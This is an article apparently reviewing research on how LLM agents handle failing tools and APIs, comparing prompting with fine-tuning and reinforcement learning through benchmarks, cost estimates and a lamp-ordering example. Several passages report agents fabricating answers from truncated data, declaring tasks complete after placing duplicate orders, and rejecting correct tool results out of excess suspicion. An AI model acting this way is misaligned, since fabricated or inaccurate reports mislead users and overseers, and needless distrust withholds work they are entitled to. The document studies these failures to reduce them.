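# Prompting versus retraining to make language models robust to tool and API failure

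## How tools fail and what a model must do about it

A large language model only produces text. To look up a price, run a program or book a flight, it needs tools such as search engines, code interpreters, databases and application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program request data or actions from another. Engineers call a model that uses such tools over several steps an agent. Tools fail when servers time out, access rights expire or databases go out of date. The agent may then repeat a request that cannot succeed, abandon a task it could have finished, or give its user a wrong figure as fact.

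Developers can respond to tool failure in two ways without changing the tools. A prompt-only method changes only the text the model reads, for example by adding a warning that tools can fail. Retraining changes a released model's weights, the numbers that determine its response to any text. How well either method works depends a good deal on the kind of failure.

### The tool-use loop

Suppose that an office manager asks an agent to order 40 desk lamps, provided that the supplier has at least 40 in stock. The agent has an inventory API, which returns the stock of an item, an ordering API, and a file with the supplier's daily stock report. The software around the model, known as the harness, runs a loop:

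1. Request. The harness sends the model the manager's request, together with descriptions of the tools.
2. Tool call. The model writes a structured request that names the inventory tool and the item, "desk lamp".
3. Execution. The harness passes this query to the inventory API. The model takes no part in the step.
4. Return. The harness adds whatever comes back to the conversation as text, for instance a stock of 212.
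5. Next step. The harness sends the whole conversation to the model again, and the model writes either another tool call (here, the order) or a final answer.

Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) point out in *Same Error, Different Recovery* that a tool failure reaches the model only as text in the conversation history. They call the first request that contains a failed return the decision step. The model can then repeat the call, change its arguments, call a different tool or answer the user. A remedy aimed at the model has to change which of these it does.

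### Four failures and the right response to each

A reported failure comes with an error signal, such as a timeout or an error code. In a silent error, the tool returns well-formed but wrong content with no error signal. Either can be transient, meaning a retry resolves it, or permanent, meaning no retry will. The ToolMaze benchmark in *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) injects all four combinations.

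| | Transient | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | The inventory API returns HTTP 503, "service unavailable". Retry. | The API returns HTTP 403, "forbidden". Switch to the daily report; without another source, stop and say so. |
| Silent | The API returns a stock of −3 because an update is half finished. Check the value, then retry. | The API returns 212 from a database that stopped updating last month. Check against the daily report and use that instead; without another source, stop and say so. |

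When a tool reports an error, the HTTP status code, a three-digit number in a web server's reply, often shows whether the failure is transient or permanent. Zhu and colleagues treat 429 (too many requests) and 503 as transient, and 403 and 410 (permanently removed) as permanent. Woo and colleagues keep a separate class for ambiguous errors, such as a missing file. The agent may then need to try another path, run another command or report to the user, and no general rule determines which.

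A model that mistakes a transient fault for a permanent one gives up too early, and a model that makes the opposite mistake wastes retries. In the test environment from *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026), each retry of a transient fault succeeds with probability one half. Three retries therefore overcome a transient fault seven times in eight, but they never overcome a permanent one.

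Silent errors are harder to handle because the agent must first notice that something may be wrong. A stock of −3 lamps is clearly suspect, since a warehouse cannot hold a negative number. The stale figure of 212 is plausible, and a second call returns 212 again, which the agent could mistake for confirmation. The agent can detect this error only by using evidence from outside the tool.

Kaynar and colleagues ran four agents on 30 tasks with real files, databases and a local web server, and injected nine types of fault, two of which returned truncated or malformed data. In 554 of the 609 runs with one of these two faults, the agent repeated the affected call at most once, and 27.8% of those 554 runs ended in a fabricated answer. In one such run, the agent added up the half of the rows it had received and reported revenue of $32,000, when the true total was $48,750. A truncated return like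 this gives an agent little reason to suspect that data is missing. Kaynar and colleagues conclude that agents accept damaged data on first contact. The number of repeated calls is an imperfect measure of this, because an agent can also check data with another tool, and most of the 554 runs did not end in fabrication.

So far the failing tool has only read data. Placing the order has a lasting effect, so the model should check whether the order went through before retrying, even when the failure is reported and transient. If the ordering API times out, the order may never have arrived, or it may have gone through and only the confirmation was lost. The manager could end up with 80 lamps if the model retries, or none if it doesn't. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) describes this dilemma as a choice between risking a duplicate and risking an unfinished task.

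In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) made the timeout message identical in both cases, so the agent could not tell them apart from the message alone. The right response is to check the list of orders and repeat the call only if the order is missing. Some services also accept an idempotency key, an identifier attached to a request so that the service carries it out at most once, however often it arrives. The key prevents a duplicate even when the first request is still in progress and its order is not yet on the list. Agents that duplicate an action seldom report it. In Li's simulated services, they declared the task complete in 90% of the episodes where this happened. A harness can enforce the check without any change to the model. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes a wrapper that verifies before it retries, which significantly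 reduced duplicates in every setting tested.

### Errors of the caller and errors of the tool

In all of these cases the agent called the tool correctly, but it can also call a tool wrongly. If the model writes "forty" where the ordering API expects a number, the API rejects the call. Woo and colleagues call such an error fixable because the error message shows what to change, and the model should repeat the call with the corrected value. If the server is down, correcting the arguments won't help.

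Error taxonomies make a similar distinction. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) lists "invocation issue" and "execution failure", an error while the tool runs, as separate ways for an agent's action to fail. A change proposal for the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to tools, lists input validation errors separately from API failures but classes both as tool execution errors. According to the protocol's *Errors* page, the model reads a tool error and can recover from it, whereas a protocol error never reaches the model. Before the change, invalid arguments counted as protocol errors, so a model could pass invalid arguments and receive no text to help it correct them.

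Errors caused by the caller can be silent too. If the manager wants white lamps and the model asks for the stock of black ones, the API returns the correct stock of black lamps and no error. Faults on the tool's side can also reach the model without an error message. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026) includes runtime errors that the server never converts into error messages, and results that go wrong after the tool has finished but before they reach the model.

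This distinction matters when judging research on retraining, much of which covers only errors caused by the caller. A model that has learned to repair its own arguments has practiced with informative error messages and with calls that succeed once corrected, but that practice doesn't help it much when a database is stale.

### Detecting, locating and planning

Sun, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Tools Fail*, put both kinds of error into one condition. Write *o* for the tool's output, *i* for the input that the model gave it, *c* for the context (everything else that the tool's correct use depends on) and *t* for the tool itself. A star marks the ideal version of each, *d* measures the distance from that ideal, and each ε is a tolerance. Then

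$$d(o,o^*)<\epsilon \;\Leftarrow\; d(i,i^*)<\epsilon_i \;\wedge\; d(c,c^*)<\epsilon_c \;\wedge\; d(t,t^*)<\epsilon_t$$

In words, the output is accurate enough if the input, the context and the tool are all accurate enough. Sun and colleagues write "if and only if" in their text, but their formula covers only the "if". That is the safer reading because two mistakes can cancel out, as when a model asks about the wrong lamp and a faulty database happens to return the right number.

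The tolerance ε depends on the task. For example, an API might misreport a supplier's stock by seven lamps when an agent needs to order 40. The order is unaffected if the supplier holds 212 and the API returns 205, but if the supplier holds 38 and the API returns 45, the agent orders lamps that do not exist. Sun and colleagues therefore count a deviation as critical only when it lowers performance on the task. An agent that investigated every small discrepancy would waste a lot of effort.

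Sun and colleagues derive three tasks for the model from this condition. The model has to detect when an output is wrong by more than the task tolerates. It has to find the source of the error, which may be the input, the context or the tool, and may lie several calls back in a longer chain. It also has to plan the recovery, either by refining (correcting the input or adding context) or by replacing (improving the tool or switching to another).

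They argue that an explicit error signal can spare the model all three tasks. This is true of a message like "quantity must be a number", but less true of a timeout on an order, which reveals a problem but not whether the order exists. A silent error gives no signal, so the model has to start with the first task, detection.

### What the scores measure

Four measures recur in this research, including the recovery rate and the adoption rate. Suppose that in the lamp order, the inventory API returns 212 when the true stock is 12. The recovery rate is the share of failures an agent encounters that it recovers from, here by checking the daily report and telling the manager that only 12 lamps are available. The adoption rate is the share of runs with a corrupted return in which the final answer repeats the corrupted content, here the 212.

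Now suppose that 212 is correct. If the agent refuses to order because 212 seems too many, it shows false distrust, which means rejecting a correct tool return. Clean accuracy is the agent's accuracy when every tool return is correct.

In a hypothetical example, two agents each attempt the task 200 times, 100 with a correct count and 100 with the false one.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 98% | 70% |
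| False distrust | 1% | 28% |
| Recovery rate | 22% | 50% |
| Adoption rate | 76% | 5% |
| Success over all 200 runs | 60% | 60% |

The agents have the same overall success score, but Agent A orders on almost any number it receives, while Agent B rejects more than a quarter of the correct ones. They tie only because half of the counts are false. If one in a hundred were false, Agent A would succeed about 97% of the time and Agent B about 70%. A benchmark that corrupts half of its returns can therefore favour a degree of suspicion that would be counterproductive in an office where the inventory API usually works.

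Real agents differ in the same way. Kaynar and colleagues classified each run with an injected fault as a correct answer, a fabrication or an honest failure, in which the agent reports that it could not get the data or gives no result. DeepSeek-V4 answered correctly somewhat more often than Claude Haiku 4.5 (67.6% of these runs versus 62.9%) and fabricated answers much less often (5.5% versus 19.0%). This matters because a user can act on an honest failure but can't tell a fabrication from a correct answer without checking it.

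Recovery rates need careful reading because each benchmark defines recovery differently. Zhu and colleagues consider only runs in which the agent encountered the fault. They count a recovery when the agent retries a transient failure successfully, finds another path, or stops because no path exists. They score completion of the whole task separately. In the invented example, Agent B stopped and reported a problem in 45 of its 100 corrupted runs. The daily report was available, so the table doesn't count these stops as recoveries. A benchmark that counted every honest stop as a recovery would raise Agent B's recovery rate from 50% to 95%, but Agent A's only from 22% to 24%.

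Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) define the adoption rate in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*. They note that adoption does not by itself prove that an agent relies on tools too much, because tools exist to supply what the model does not know from its training, such as a supplier's stock. They therefore also measure adoption on questions that the model answers correctly without the tool, and call this the override rate.

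False distrust is the easiest measure for studies to leave out, and often the only sign of it is a drop in clean accuracy. When Yang and colleagues told models to compare tool results with the models' own knowledge, accuracy with correct web-search results fell by about three points, which the researchers suggest may reflect doubt about reliable information. Sun and colleagues observed false distrust directly in tests with a calculator that sometimes gave wrong results. When models reasoned step by step about whether to accept an output, most of their errors were rejections of correct outputs.

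### Two ways of changing the weights

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example transcripts. Developers collect records of tasks done well, such as one in which an agent got the 503 error, retried and then ordered the lamps. They then adjust the model's weights to make each successive piece of the agent's text more probable. The result depends heavily on which records they choose. Yang and colleagues trained one version of their models only on successful runs with correct returns, and another on a set that also included runs in which the agent had resisted a corrupted return.

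In reinforcement learning (RL), the model tries a task many times, a scoring rule gives each attempt a numerical reward, and an algorithm changes the weights to make attempts with high rewards more likely. Yang and colleagues used a form of RL called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same task and makes each one more or less likely depending on how far its reward is above or below the group's average. The scoring rule determines which behaviour is reinforced. Rewarding every completed order for lamps would favour an agent that placed orders regardless of the inventory count, and if every refusal were rewarded, the agent could collect the reward without ever calling the inventory API.

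## What prompting alone means, and why it is attractive

A method counts as prompt-only if it changes only the text a model reads and the harness makes no requests to a language model beyond those the ordinary tool-use loop requires. Developers can change the text anywhere in the conversation, such as in the opening instructions, in the tool descriptions or next to an error message.

The limit on model calls matters when comparing prompting with retraining. If only one of two agents gets a second attempt at every tool call, the difference in their scores may come from the second attempt rather than the wording of the prompt.

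| Method | What the harness adds | Prompt-only? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed warning that tools can fail | Text | Yes |
| Instruction to verify returns | Text | Yes, though the model may make more tool calls |
| Note after a failed call, chosen by a rule | Text | Yes |
| Recovery example retrieved during the task | Text | Yes, unless a language model selects or writes it |
| Repair prompt after a failed validation | Text and at least one model call | No |
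| Second model as critic | Text and at least one model call per turn | No |

### Cases near the boundary

The simplest form of prompting is a fixed warning. Zhu and colleagues wrote a failure-aware prompt for ToolMaze that tells the agent that tools may fail and outlines how to recover. Their standard prompt, the baseline, omits this guidance but forbids the agent from replacing a tool result with its own knowledge. Any gain from the warning is therefore measured against those particular instructions.

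An instruction to verify is harder to classify. Suppose the agent in the lamp order is told to "compare the stock with the daily report before ordering". The harness adds no call of its own, but the model now writes an extra tool call, and the loop runs for another turn. The method is still prompt-only because the model decides to make the call, but it adds more work than the short instruction suggests. Developers also have limited control over how many checks the model makes. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) tested several prompts meant to discourage unnecessary tool calls and found that they did not remove those calls selectively, and that accuracy fell most on hard tasks. An instruction to check "when in doubt" might be just as imprecise at adding checks, though the experiment did not test that.

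Software can also wait until a tool call fails before adding text. Woo and colleagues built a layer that recognises failed calls by fixed rules and inserts a note containing the call, the error and one sentence of guidance (for example, that a retry should succeed). On reported failures in ToolMaze, the note raised the pass rate by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7–8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32–70 billion. It had no measurable effect on Loud/Quiet, a set of 24 longer tasks. Several agent frameworks have similar handlers, such as Claude Code, which lets developers add context after a failed tool call. Woo and colleagues found no controlled evaluation of any of these handlers. LangChain also offers a component that retries the tool itself, but this is a change to the harness rather than a form of prompting, because the model may never learn that the first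 attempt failed.

A retrieved example works in much the same way. When the inventory API returns a 503, the harness could look up a transcript of an agent recovering from the same error and paste it into the conversation. The method stays prompt-only if the harness finds the transcript by error code, but not if it asks a language model to choose or adapt one.

ToolPulse, described in *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (Yang, Liu and Sun, 2026), has some versions that use prompting alone and others that go beyond it. It watches for signs of trouble, such as the same search three times in a row, and then adds a short reminder, longer guidance, a structured display of the relevant text, or advice from an auxiliary language model. Only the last of these needs a language model to write the help, which takes it beyond prompting alone. ToolPulse also goes beyond prompting in that it can hold back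 a tool call before it runs. In 1,350 runs on 90 bug-fixing tasks, the short reminders had the highest overall rate of substantive corrections, so the auxiliary model brought no general advantage. The share of bugs fixed stayed close to the baseline with every kind of help.

### Two methods that add model calls

SchemaShield-Lite, which Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026) present in *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, repairs invalid tool calls. Its target is interface drift, in which the description of a tool changes but its function does not. The supplier might rename the field "item" to "product", or add a second tool that looks much like the first. The method has three steps:

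1. Validation. An ordinary program checks the tool name, the required fields and the structure of the arguments.
2. Choice of tool. If the call names no tool, the harness asks the model to choose again from the visible tools.
3. Repair. The harness sends the model the task, the invalid call, the list of errors and a compact "tool card" with the current fields and their types. The model then gets one chance to correct the call.

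The researchers tested Qwen3.5-9B on 300 examples from DICE-BENCH, which places tool calls in conversations among several people, and 200 from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). Under drift, repair raised accuracy from 71.7% to 81.3% on DICE-BENCH and from 58.0% to 80.5% on BFCL. In separate runs, a second attempt without feedback reached only 72.7% and 61.0%, so most of the gain comes from the list of errors and the restriction to one tool rather than from the extra call. Repair increased token use by 32.6% on DICE-BENCH and 47.1% on BFCL, and added about 3.5 seconds per example in a timed run on BFCL.

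The benefit was smaller on other model families. Llama-4-Scout rose only from 63.5% to 66.5% on BFCL because it often left out the tool name. GPT-4o-mini had lost little to drift, and its gain from 84.0% to 86.0% was not statistically significant.

Part of SchemaShield-Lite, the tool card, also works as a prompt-only method. With the card in the first prompt and validation and repair switched off, Qwen3.5-9B scored 81.0% on BFCL, against 79.5% for the full method in the same series of runs. On DICE-BENCH, the card alone scored 77.0% and the full method 82.7%. The researchers treat the results of this series as upper bounds because the repair stage was given the correct tool. Still, the BFCL result suggests that a clearer tool description can sometimes prevent errors that would otherwise need an extra call to repair.

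*ToolCritic* (Hamad, Xu and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes a second model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama, to detect eight kinds of mistake in an agent's replies, such as calling a tool before the user has supplied all the details, or contradicting what the tool returned. The training and test data came from 2,400 dialogues with one inserted mistake each and 2,400 without. The critic checks each reply before the user sees it. If it detects a mistake, it explains the problem and the agent revises the reply once. This takes one extra model call per turn, or two when the critic detects a mistake. The agent's weights never change, but the developer has to train and run another model, which involves much of the work and expense that prompting is supposed to avoid.

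With ToolCritic, Claude 3 Sonnet made all the necessary tool calls, and no unnecessary ones with real-world effects, in 27.88% of dialogues, up from 14.15%. The rate was 16.62% when the model reviewed its own replies and 19.95% when it was told only the type of mistake, without an explanation. Mistral Large 2 improved less with ToolCritic, from 7.35% to 10.61%. The researchers gave the agent the correct conversation history at every turn, so the test does not show how mistakes would accumulate in a live conversation. They also don't claim that ToolCritic works for tools outside the training set.

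A critic's value seems to depend on how much information its warning gives the agent. The basic warning in *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) contains only a statement that the action may lead to failure and a request to reconsider. In one set of runs, such interventions had neutral to slightly negative effects.

SchemaShield-Lite and ToolCritic mainly address the agent's mistakes rather than tool failures. SchemaShield-Lite validates requests, so it would pass a correct request to a database that stopped updating last month. ToolCritic learned from errors the agent made.

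### The case for prompting and the objections to it

The most practical argument for prompting is access. A developer who uses a model through an API can change its input but usually not its weights. Some companies let customers fine-tune closed models on the company's servers, but this option is becoming less common. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company closed its self-serve fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026 and will accept no new training jobs from existing ones after January 6, 2027. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide has a similar notice, so the closure affects RL as well as SFT. Prompting may then be the only option, though that doesn't make it effective. Developers who use open-weight models don't face this limit, because anyone can download and train the weights.

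Prompting also needs no failure data at the start. Anyone who knows what a 503 means can write a useful instruction, whereas *PALADIN* (Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues, 2025) used more than 50,000 annotated examples of recovery for training. A developer still needs failures to test the instruction, and knowing the actual errors improves it. Woo and colleagues wrote their rules from the standard messages of common software, without looking at ToolMaze. The rules gave the right guidance for 29.8% of ToolMaze's reported errors, the wrong guidance for 3.9% and none for the rest. Guidance based on each fault's exact type scored 17 to 19 points higher.

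Prompts are also faster to change. A developer can rewrite a harmful instruction in minutes, while a new training run takes longer and may need new data. The difference is smaller for withdrawing a change, because a developer who kept the old weights can switch back to them. Withdrawing an instruction also doesn't undo what the agent did under it, such as ordering the lamps twice, and the instruction stops helping once it is removed. By contrast, in *Bench2Robust* (2026), a model trained by RL with recovery information in its context remained 6.3 to 6.9 points more robust than the base model after the researchers removed that information.

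A manager or an auditor can read an instruction, but nobody can read a retry policy from a model's billions of weights. Developers can also keep every version of the instruction with their code. OpenAI plans to shut down its own prompt storage on November 30, 2026, and now recommends moving reusable prompts into application code. However, the text shows only what the developer asked for, not whether the model will comply. When Woo and colleagues added "Do not call any tool again" to a note about an error that no retry could fix, Llama-3.1-8B called a tool in all 60 cases. It stopped in 59 of 60 when they put the note in a new user message after the failed call, so the position of an instruction can matter more than its wording. Notes that software inserts during a task also complicate an audit. In this system, they never entered the agent's stored conversation, so an auditor would also have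 to check the server's log.

Whether a prompt carries over to the next model is more doubtful. Copying the text takes no effort, whereas fine-tuned weights belong to one base model, and OpenAI disables a fine-tuned model when it retires the base. (The training data can still serve for the next model, but the developer has to pay for another training run.) The effect of the text may not survive the copying, though:

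- On chess puzzles, *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) found that a prompt optimized for one model helped all seven others. The prompt with the largest gain on its own model made five of the seven others worse.
- On programming tasks, *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026) reports an average gain of 3.5 points from a model's own prompt and 1.3 points from another model's.
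- On a test of whether one statement follows from another, prompts borrowed from other models lowered accuracy by 1.4% on average in *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026).
- Transfer was the usual result in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026), which shortened prompts containing worked examples. Yet one prompt made with Qwen-2.5-32B failed on all five other models.

*Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) cites earlier work in which the best prompt templates did not transfer even within one model family. None of these experiments involved failing tools, and a plain warning may transfer better than a prompt tuned to one model. But Woo and colleagues' notes were plain, and their effect still varied between models. In a small test with a service that failed temporarily, adding the notes raised Qwen3-32B's success rate from 50% to 100% but lowered Qwen3-8B's from 50% to 33%. With only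 six tasks per model, the exact figures mean little, but they are reason enough to retest an instruction whenever the model changes.

Finally, a prompt does not permanently change the model's other abilities, since deleting the text restores the original model exactly. While the text is there, however, it can affect anything the agent does. In one version of the notes, Woo and colleagues removed the failed call from the conversation and described it in a note instead. This helped most models retry or correct a call, but the share of cases in which Llama-3.3-70B rightly stopped after an unfixable error fell from 95% to 2%. A fixed warning could also affect the agent when every tool works, because it is always in the prompt. A note added only after a detected failure avoids this risk, and Woo and colleagues found in their checks that requests without a detected failure were identical to the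 originals.

### What an instruction costs

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and companies charge per million tokens. Anthropic's *Pricing* page lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens. As an illustration, suppose that an instruction is 300 tokens long, the agent takes ten turns per task, and retraining would cost $20,000 for data and computing. The model reads the instruction once per turn, which adds 3,000 input tokens, or $0.012, per task. The instruction would cost more than retraining only after about 1.7 million tasks.

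Prompt caching further reduces the cost of the instruction. The company stores text it has already processed and charges less when the next request begins with the same text. For Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic charges $5 per million tokens to store text for five minutes and $0.20 per million each time it reads the stored text, which also renews the storage. Storing the instruction once and reading it nine times costs about $0.002.

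Verification raises the cost. Suppose the instruction leads the model to make one extra check per task, reading a conversation of 8,000 tokens and writing 150. Without caching, that turn costs $0.035, nearly three times as much as the instruction itself.

| Cost added by the prompt | Per task | Tasks needed to reach $20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction, no caching | $0.012 | 1.7 million |
| Instruction, with caching | $0.002 | 9.8 million |
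| Instruction and one check, no caching | $0.047 | 430,000 |
| Instruction and one check, with caching | $0.007 | 3.0 million |

The last two rows are fair to prompting only if the retrained model skips the check. If it also makes the check, both methods incur that cost and the first two rows apply. The calculation also assumes that both models cost the same per token. If retraining made a half-price model good enough, a task with 50,000 input tokens would cost $0.10 less without caching, and the training would pay for itself after 200,000 tasks. But if the developer replaces the retrained model after a year, reaching the original break-even point of 1.7 million tasks would require about 4,600 tasks a day.

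## Prompts for failures the tool reports

An HTTP 503 response from the inventory API signals a failure, but the agent still has to choose between retrying the call, switching to another source, and stopping with an honest report. A failure-aware prompt supplies a policy for this choice. For the lamp order, three sentences might be enough: "If a tool is temporarily unavailable, call it again. If it stays unavailable, use the daily stock report. If neither works, place no order and explain why."

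Models often fail to follow such a policy unless the prompt states it. In ToolMaze, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of the tasks when every tool worked, but only 49% when one tool returned a temporary error that a single retry would have cleared. Adding a few sentences to the prompt closed almost the whole gap. The added sentences helped some other models much less, and they helped less with failures that no retry can fix.

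### How ToolMaze works

Zhu and colleagues built ToolMaze from 270 simulated tools for finance, travel, office work, shopping, smart homes and general use. It has 400 base tasks, 100 at each of four levels:

- Level 1 is a single chain of about five tool calls with no alternatives.
- Level 2 adds a substitute for at least one step, such as a second weather service.
- Level 3 lets the agent replace one series of tools with a different series.
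- Level 4 combines several such choices in tasks that take about eleven calls.

ToolMaze runs each task five times, once without a fault and once with each combination of failure (reported or silent) and duration (transient or permanent), for a total of 2,000 test cases. A transient fault affects only the first call, so one retry always clears it. After a permanent fault, the alternatives to the failed tool still work, so the agent can switch if the task offers one. On level 1, the only correct response to a permanent fault is to stop and report the failure. The software returns the error instead of running the tool, so retrying is safer than in an office, where it could place an order twice.

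The standard prompt tells the agent to complete every part of the request, to take every fact from a tool call, and never to report a step as done without the tool's result. The failure-aware prompt keeps these rules and adds:

- a warning that tools may occasionally fail or return unexpected data
- a remark that different combinations of tools may accomplish the same sub-task
- an instruction to consider whether returned data is complete, plausible and of the right type
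- an instruction to stop and report the failed step if no available tool can do it.

It contains no direct instruction for the agent to retry. The only mention of retrying is in a sample message for an abandoned task, in which a tool returned corrupted data "after retry".

Besides success and recovery, the benchmark measures the cost of recovery. Let *c* be the number of tool calls that the agent makes from the first faulty return to the end, *c\** the smallest number that would have been enough, and *s* equal to 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 if it doesn't. The cost is

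$$1-\frac{c^*}{\max(c,\,c^*)}\cdot s$$

An agent that makes eight calls when four would be enough has a cost of 0.5, and an agent that fails has a cost of 1. The composite score is the average of the success rate, the recovery rate and one minus the cost.

The composite score can mislead because a run that breaks down before it reaches the fault counts as having no recovery cost. Partly for this reason, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 under the standard prompt (31.6 versus 27.4), although it completed fewer tasks (21.9% versus 33.0%). The separate success and recovery rates are easier to interpret.

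### What the warning achieved

All nine models had higher composite scores with the failure-aware prompt. Zhu and colleagues report gains of 1.5 to 20.8 points, though the smallest gain in their results table is 1.0, for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The three proprietary models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) gained between 14 and 21 points, and no open-weight model gained more than 9. Gemini and GPT-5.5 ranked first and second with this prompt, but they also generated the benchmark's tasks, which may have given them some advantage.

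The table shows the percentage of tasks that six of the models completed, first with the standard prompt and then with the failure-aware one.

| Model | No fault | Reported, transient | Reported, permanent | Silent, transient | Silent, permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.00 → 76.25 | 49.00 → 75.50 | 27.00 → 39.50 | 5.75 → 27.75 | 6.00 → 25.25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.25 → 68.75 | 59.75 → 65.25 | 30.00 → 42.50 | 6.75 → 43.25 | 9.00 → 34.00 |
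| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 69.75 → 68.00 | 68.00 → 71.25 | 34.75 → 46.75 | 12.00 → 25.50 | 9.75 → 19.75 |
| GLM-5.1 | 75.75 → 74.75 | 60.00 → 66.25 | 32.50 → 37.00 | 8.00 → 14.75 | 8.50 → 17.00 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.25 → 44.50 | 42.50 → 48.50 | 15.50 → 27.75 | 4.75 → 11.25 | 4.75 → 8.25 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 56.50 → 55.50 | 36.50 → 44.25 | 22.75 → 25.25 | 9.50 → 9.25 | 7.25 → 9.00 |

Claude had the most room to improve on reported transient failures. With the warning, it did almost as well as when nothing failed, and its recovery cost fell from 49% to 23%. DeepSeek gained only three points because it already handled these failures well without the warning.

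With the failure-aware prompt, the nine models recovered from 81.4% of the reported transient failures they met, but only 38.1% of the reported permanent ones. Without the warning, they recovered from about 29% of the permanent ones. Switching or stopping seems to be harder for these models than retrying.

Models were especially unlikely to stop without instructions. On level 1, where a permanent fault leaves no other route, no model succeeded in more than 9% of cases under the standard prompt. In one example, the agent received a permanent error but still called the later tools in the chain. The warning raised Gemini's success in these cases from 9% to 60%, but Claude's only from 6% to 21%.

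An instruction to stop can also make an agent give up too early. With the warning, GPT-5.5 recovered from 85.7% of the reported permanent failures on level 1. On level 3, where the correct response is to switch to another series of tools, it recovered from 5.2%, down from 11.1% with the standard prompt. Its success on reported transient failures at that level also fell, from 74% to 64%. Some of this may be chance, since each level has only 100 tasks, but the pattern fits a model that follows the instruction to stop more readily than the hint about other tools.

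It is less certain whether the warning does harm when every tool works. Zhu and colleagues write that they used the failure-aware prompt only in the conditions with faults, but their table also lists scores for it without faults. If those scores come from runs with the warning, success fell for six models and rose for three, an average loss of half a point. The largest drop was 3.5 points, for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. With 400 tasks and randomly sampled answers, differences of this size could easily arise by chance, so the table gives no clear evidence of harm.

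### Silent errors and larger models

The most surprising gains came on silent errors, for which the prompt gives only a general instruction to check the data. Gemini's success rate on silent transient errors rose from 6.75% to 43.25%, while MiniMax's did not improve. Even with the warning, the nine models recovered on average from only 27.7% of silent transient errors and 17.6% of silent permanent ones.

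These errors were also easier to spot than many real ones. ToolMaze's instructions for generating them require that they can be detected by common sense or basic logic alone. Examples include a negative price and a list of two items with a stated count of ten. In the lamp order, a similar error would be a stock of −3, rather than the plausible but outdated figure of 212.

Zhu and colleagues also found that, across the six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with 17.85 points more success on fault-free tasks but only 4.88 points more recovery. They conclude that recovery is a distinct ability that neither scale nor superficial prompting provides.

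That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. The six models come from four families and differ in training as well as size, so a line fitted to their scores cannot isolate the effect of size. The fit also leaves out the three proprietary models, which gained the most from the warning. Claude's rise from 49.0% to 75.5% on reported transient failures suggests that at least one model could already recover but didn't until the prompt mentioned failure.

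### Where the model reads the error

ToolMaze's warning sits at the start of the conversation, before anything has failed. Woo and colleagues studied the moment after a failure and asked whether the position of an error message affects what the model does next. In their first experiment, they wrote 60 scenarios with read-only tools, such as one that looks up a parcel, and made each tool fail in a transient, fixable or unrecoverable way. They presented each failure in four forms:

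1. The error stays in the tool return, where the harness normally puts it.
2. The error stays there, followed by one sentence of guidance. For a transient failure, the sentence describes the failure as temporary and a retry as likely to succeed.
3. The failed call and its error disappear from the conversation, and a note at the end of the user's message describes them.
4. The same note appears with the guidance added.

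The table shows how often each model correctly repeated the call after a transient failure.

| Model | Error in tool return | With guidance | Note in user's message | Note with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37% | 43% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 8% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 12% | 23% | 95% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 30% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
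| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 33% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 42% | 78% | 97% | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 32% | 55% | 92% | 100% |

Qwen3-8B never retried when the error appeared in the tool return, and telling it that a retry should work made little difference. It always retried when the same error appeared in the user's message. A developer who tested only errors in the user's message might conclude that this model cannot learn from a prompt to retry.

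However, moving the error without adding guidance reduced Qwen2.5-7B's rate of correctly stopping after an unrecoverable error from 100% to 30%, and Qwen3-8B's from 100% to 60%. The note apparently encouraged another call whether or not one made sense. Adding guidance restored correct stopping in both models, but it didn't help Llama-3.1-8B, which hardly ever stopped in any of the four forms.

In a second experiment, Woo and colleagues therefore kept the failed call in the conversation and put the note and guidance in a new user message after it. This fixed the earlier problem with Llama-3.3-70B, which now stopped correctly in every unrecoverable case. The researchers also inserted errors at 30 points in real coding sessions and tested the new form there. One model took the right next step in 55.6% of cases and another in 57.8%, about 34 percentage points more than with the unmodified conversation.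 The new form worked less well for Llama-3.1-8B, which retried a temporarily failed call in 82% of cases, compared with 100% when the note replaced the failed call.

This second form produced the 14.2-point gain on ToolMaze's reported failures described above. For the smaller models, nearly all of the gain came from retries. Their success rose from 2.7% to 28.3% on transient faults, but only from 48.3% to 51.0% on permanent ones. The larger models improved on both, from 45% to 55% on transient faults and from 51% to 62% on permanent ones. These runs used only level 1, where success on a permanent fault meant that the agent stopped, so they don't show whether a note helps an agent switch to another tool.

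### Error flags and their limits

Software can add a note after a failure only if it recognises the failure. Some tool protocols provide a flag for this, such as "is_error" in Anthropic's API and "isError" in the Model Context Protocol. The harness or the tool's server can set the flag, so other software can detect the failure without searching the text for words like "timeout".

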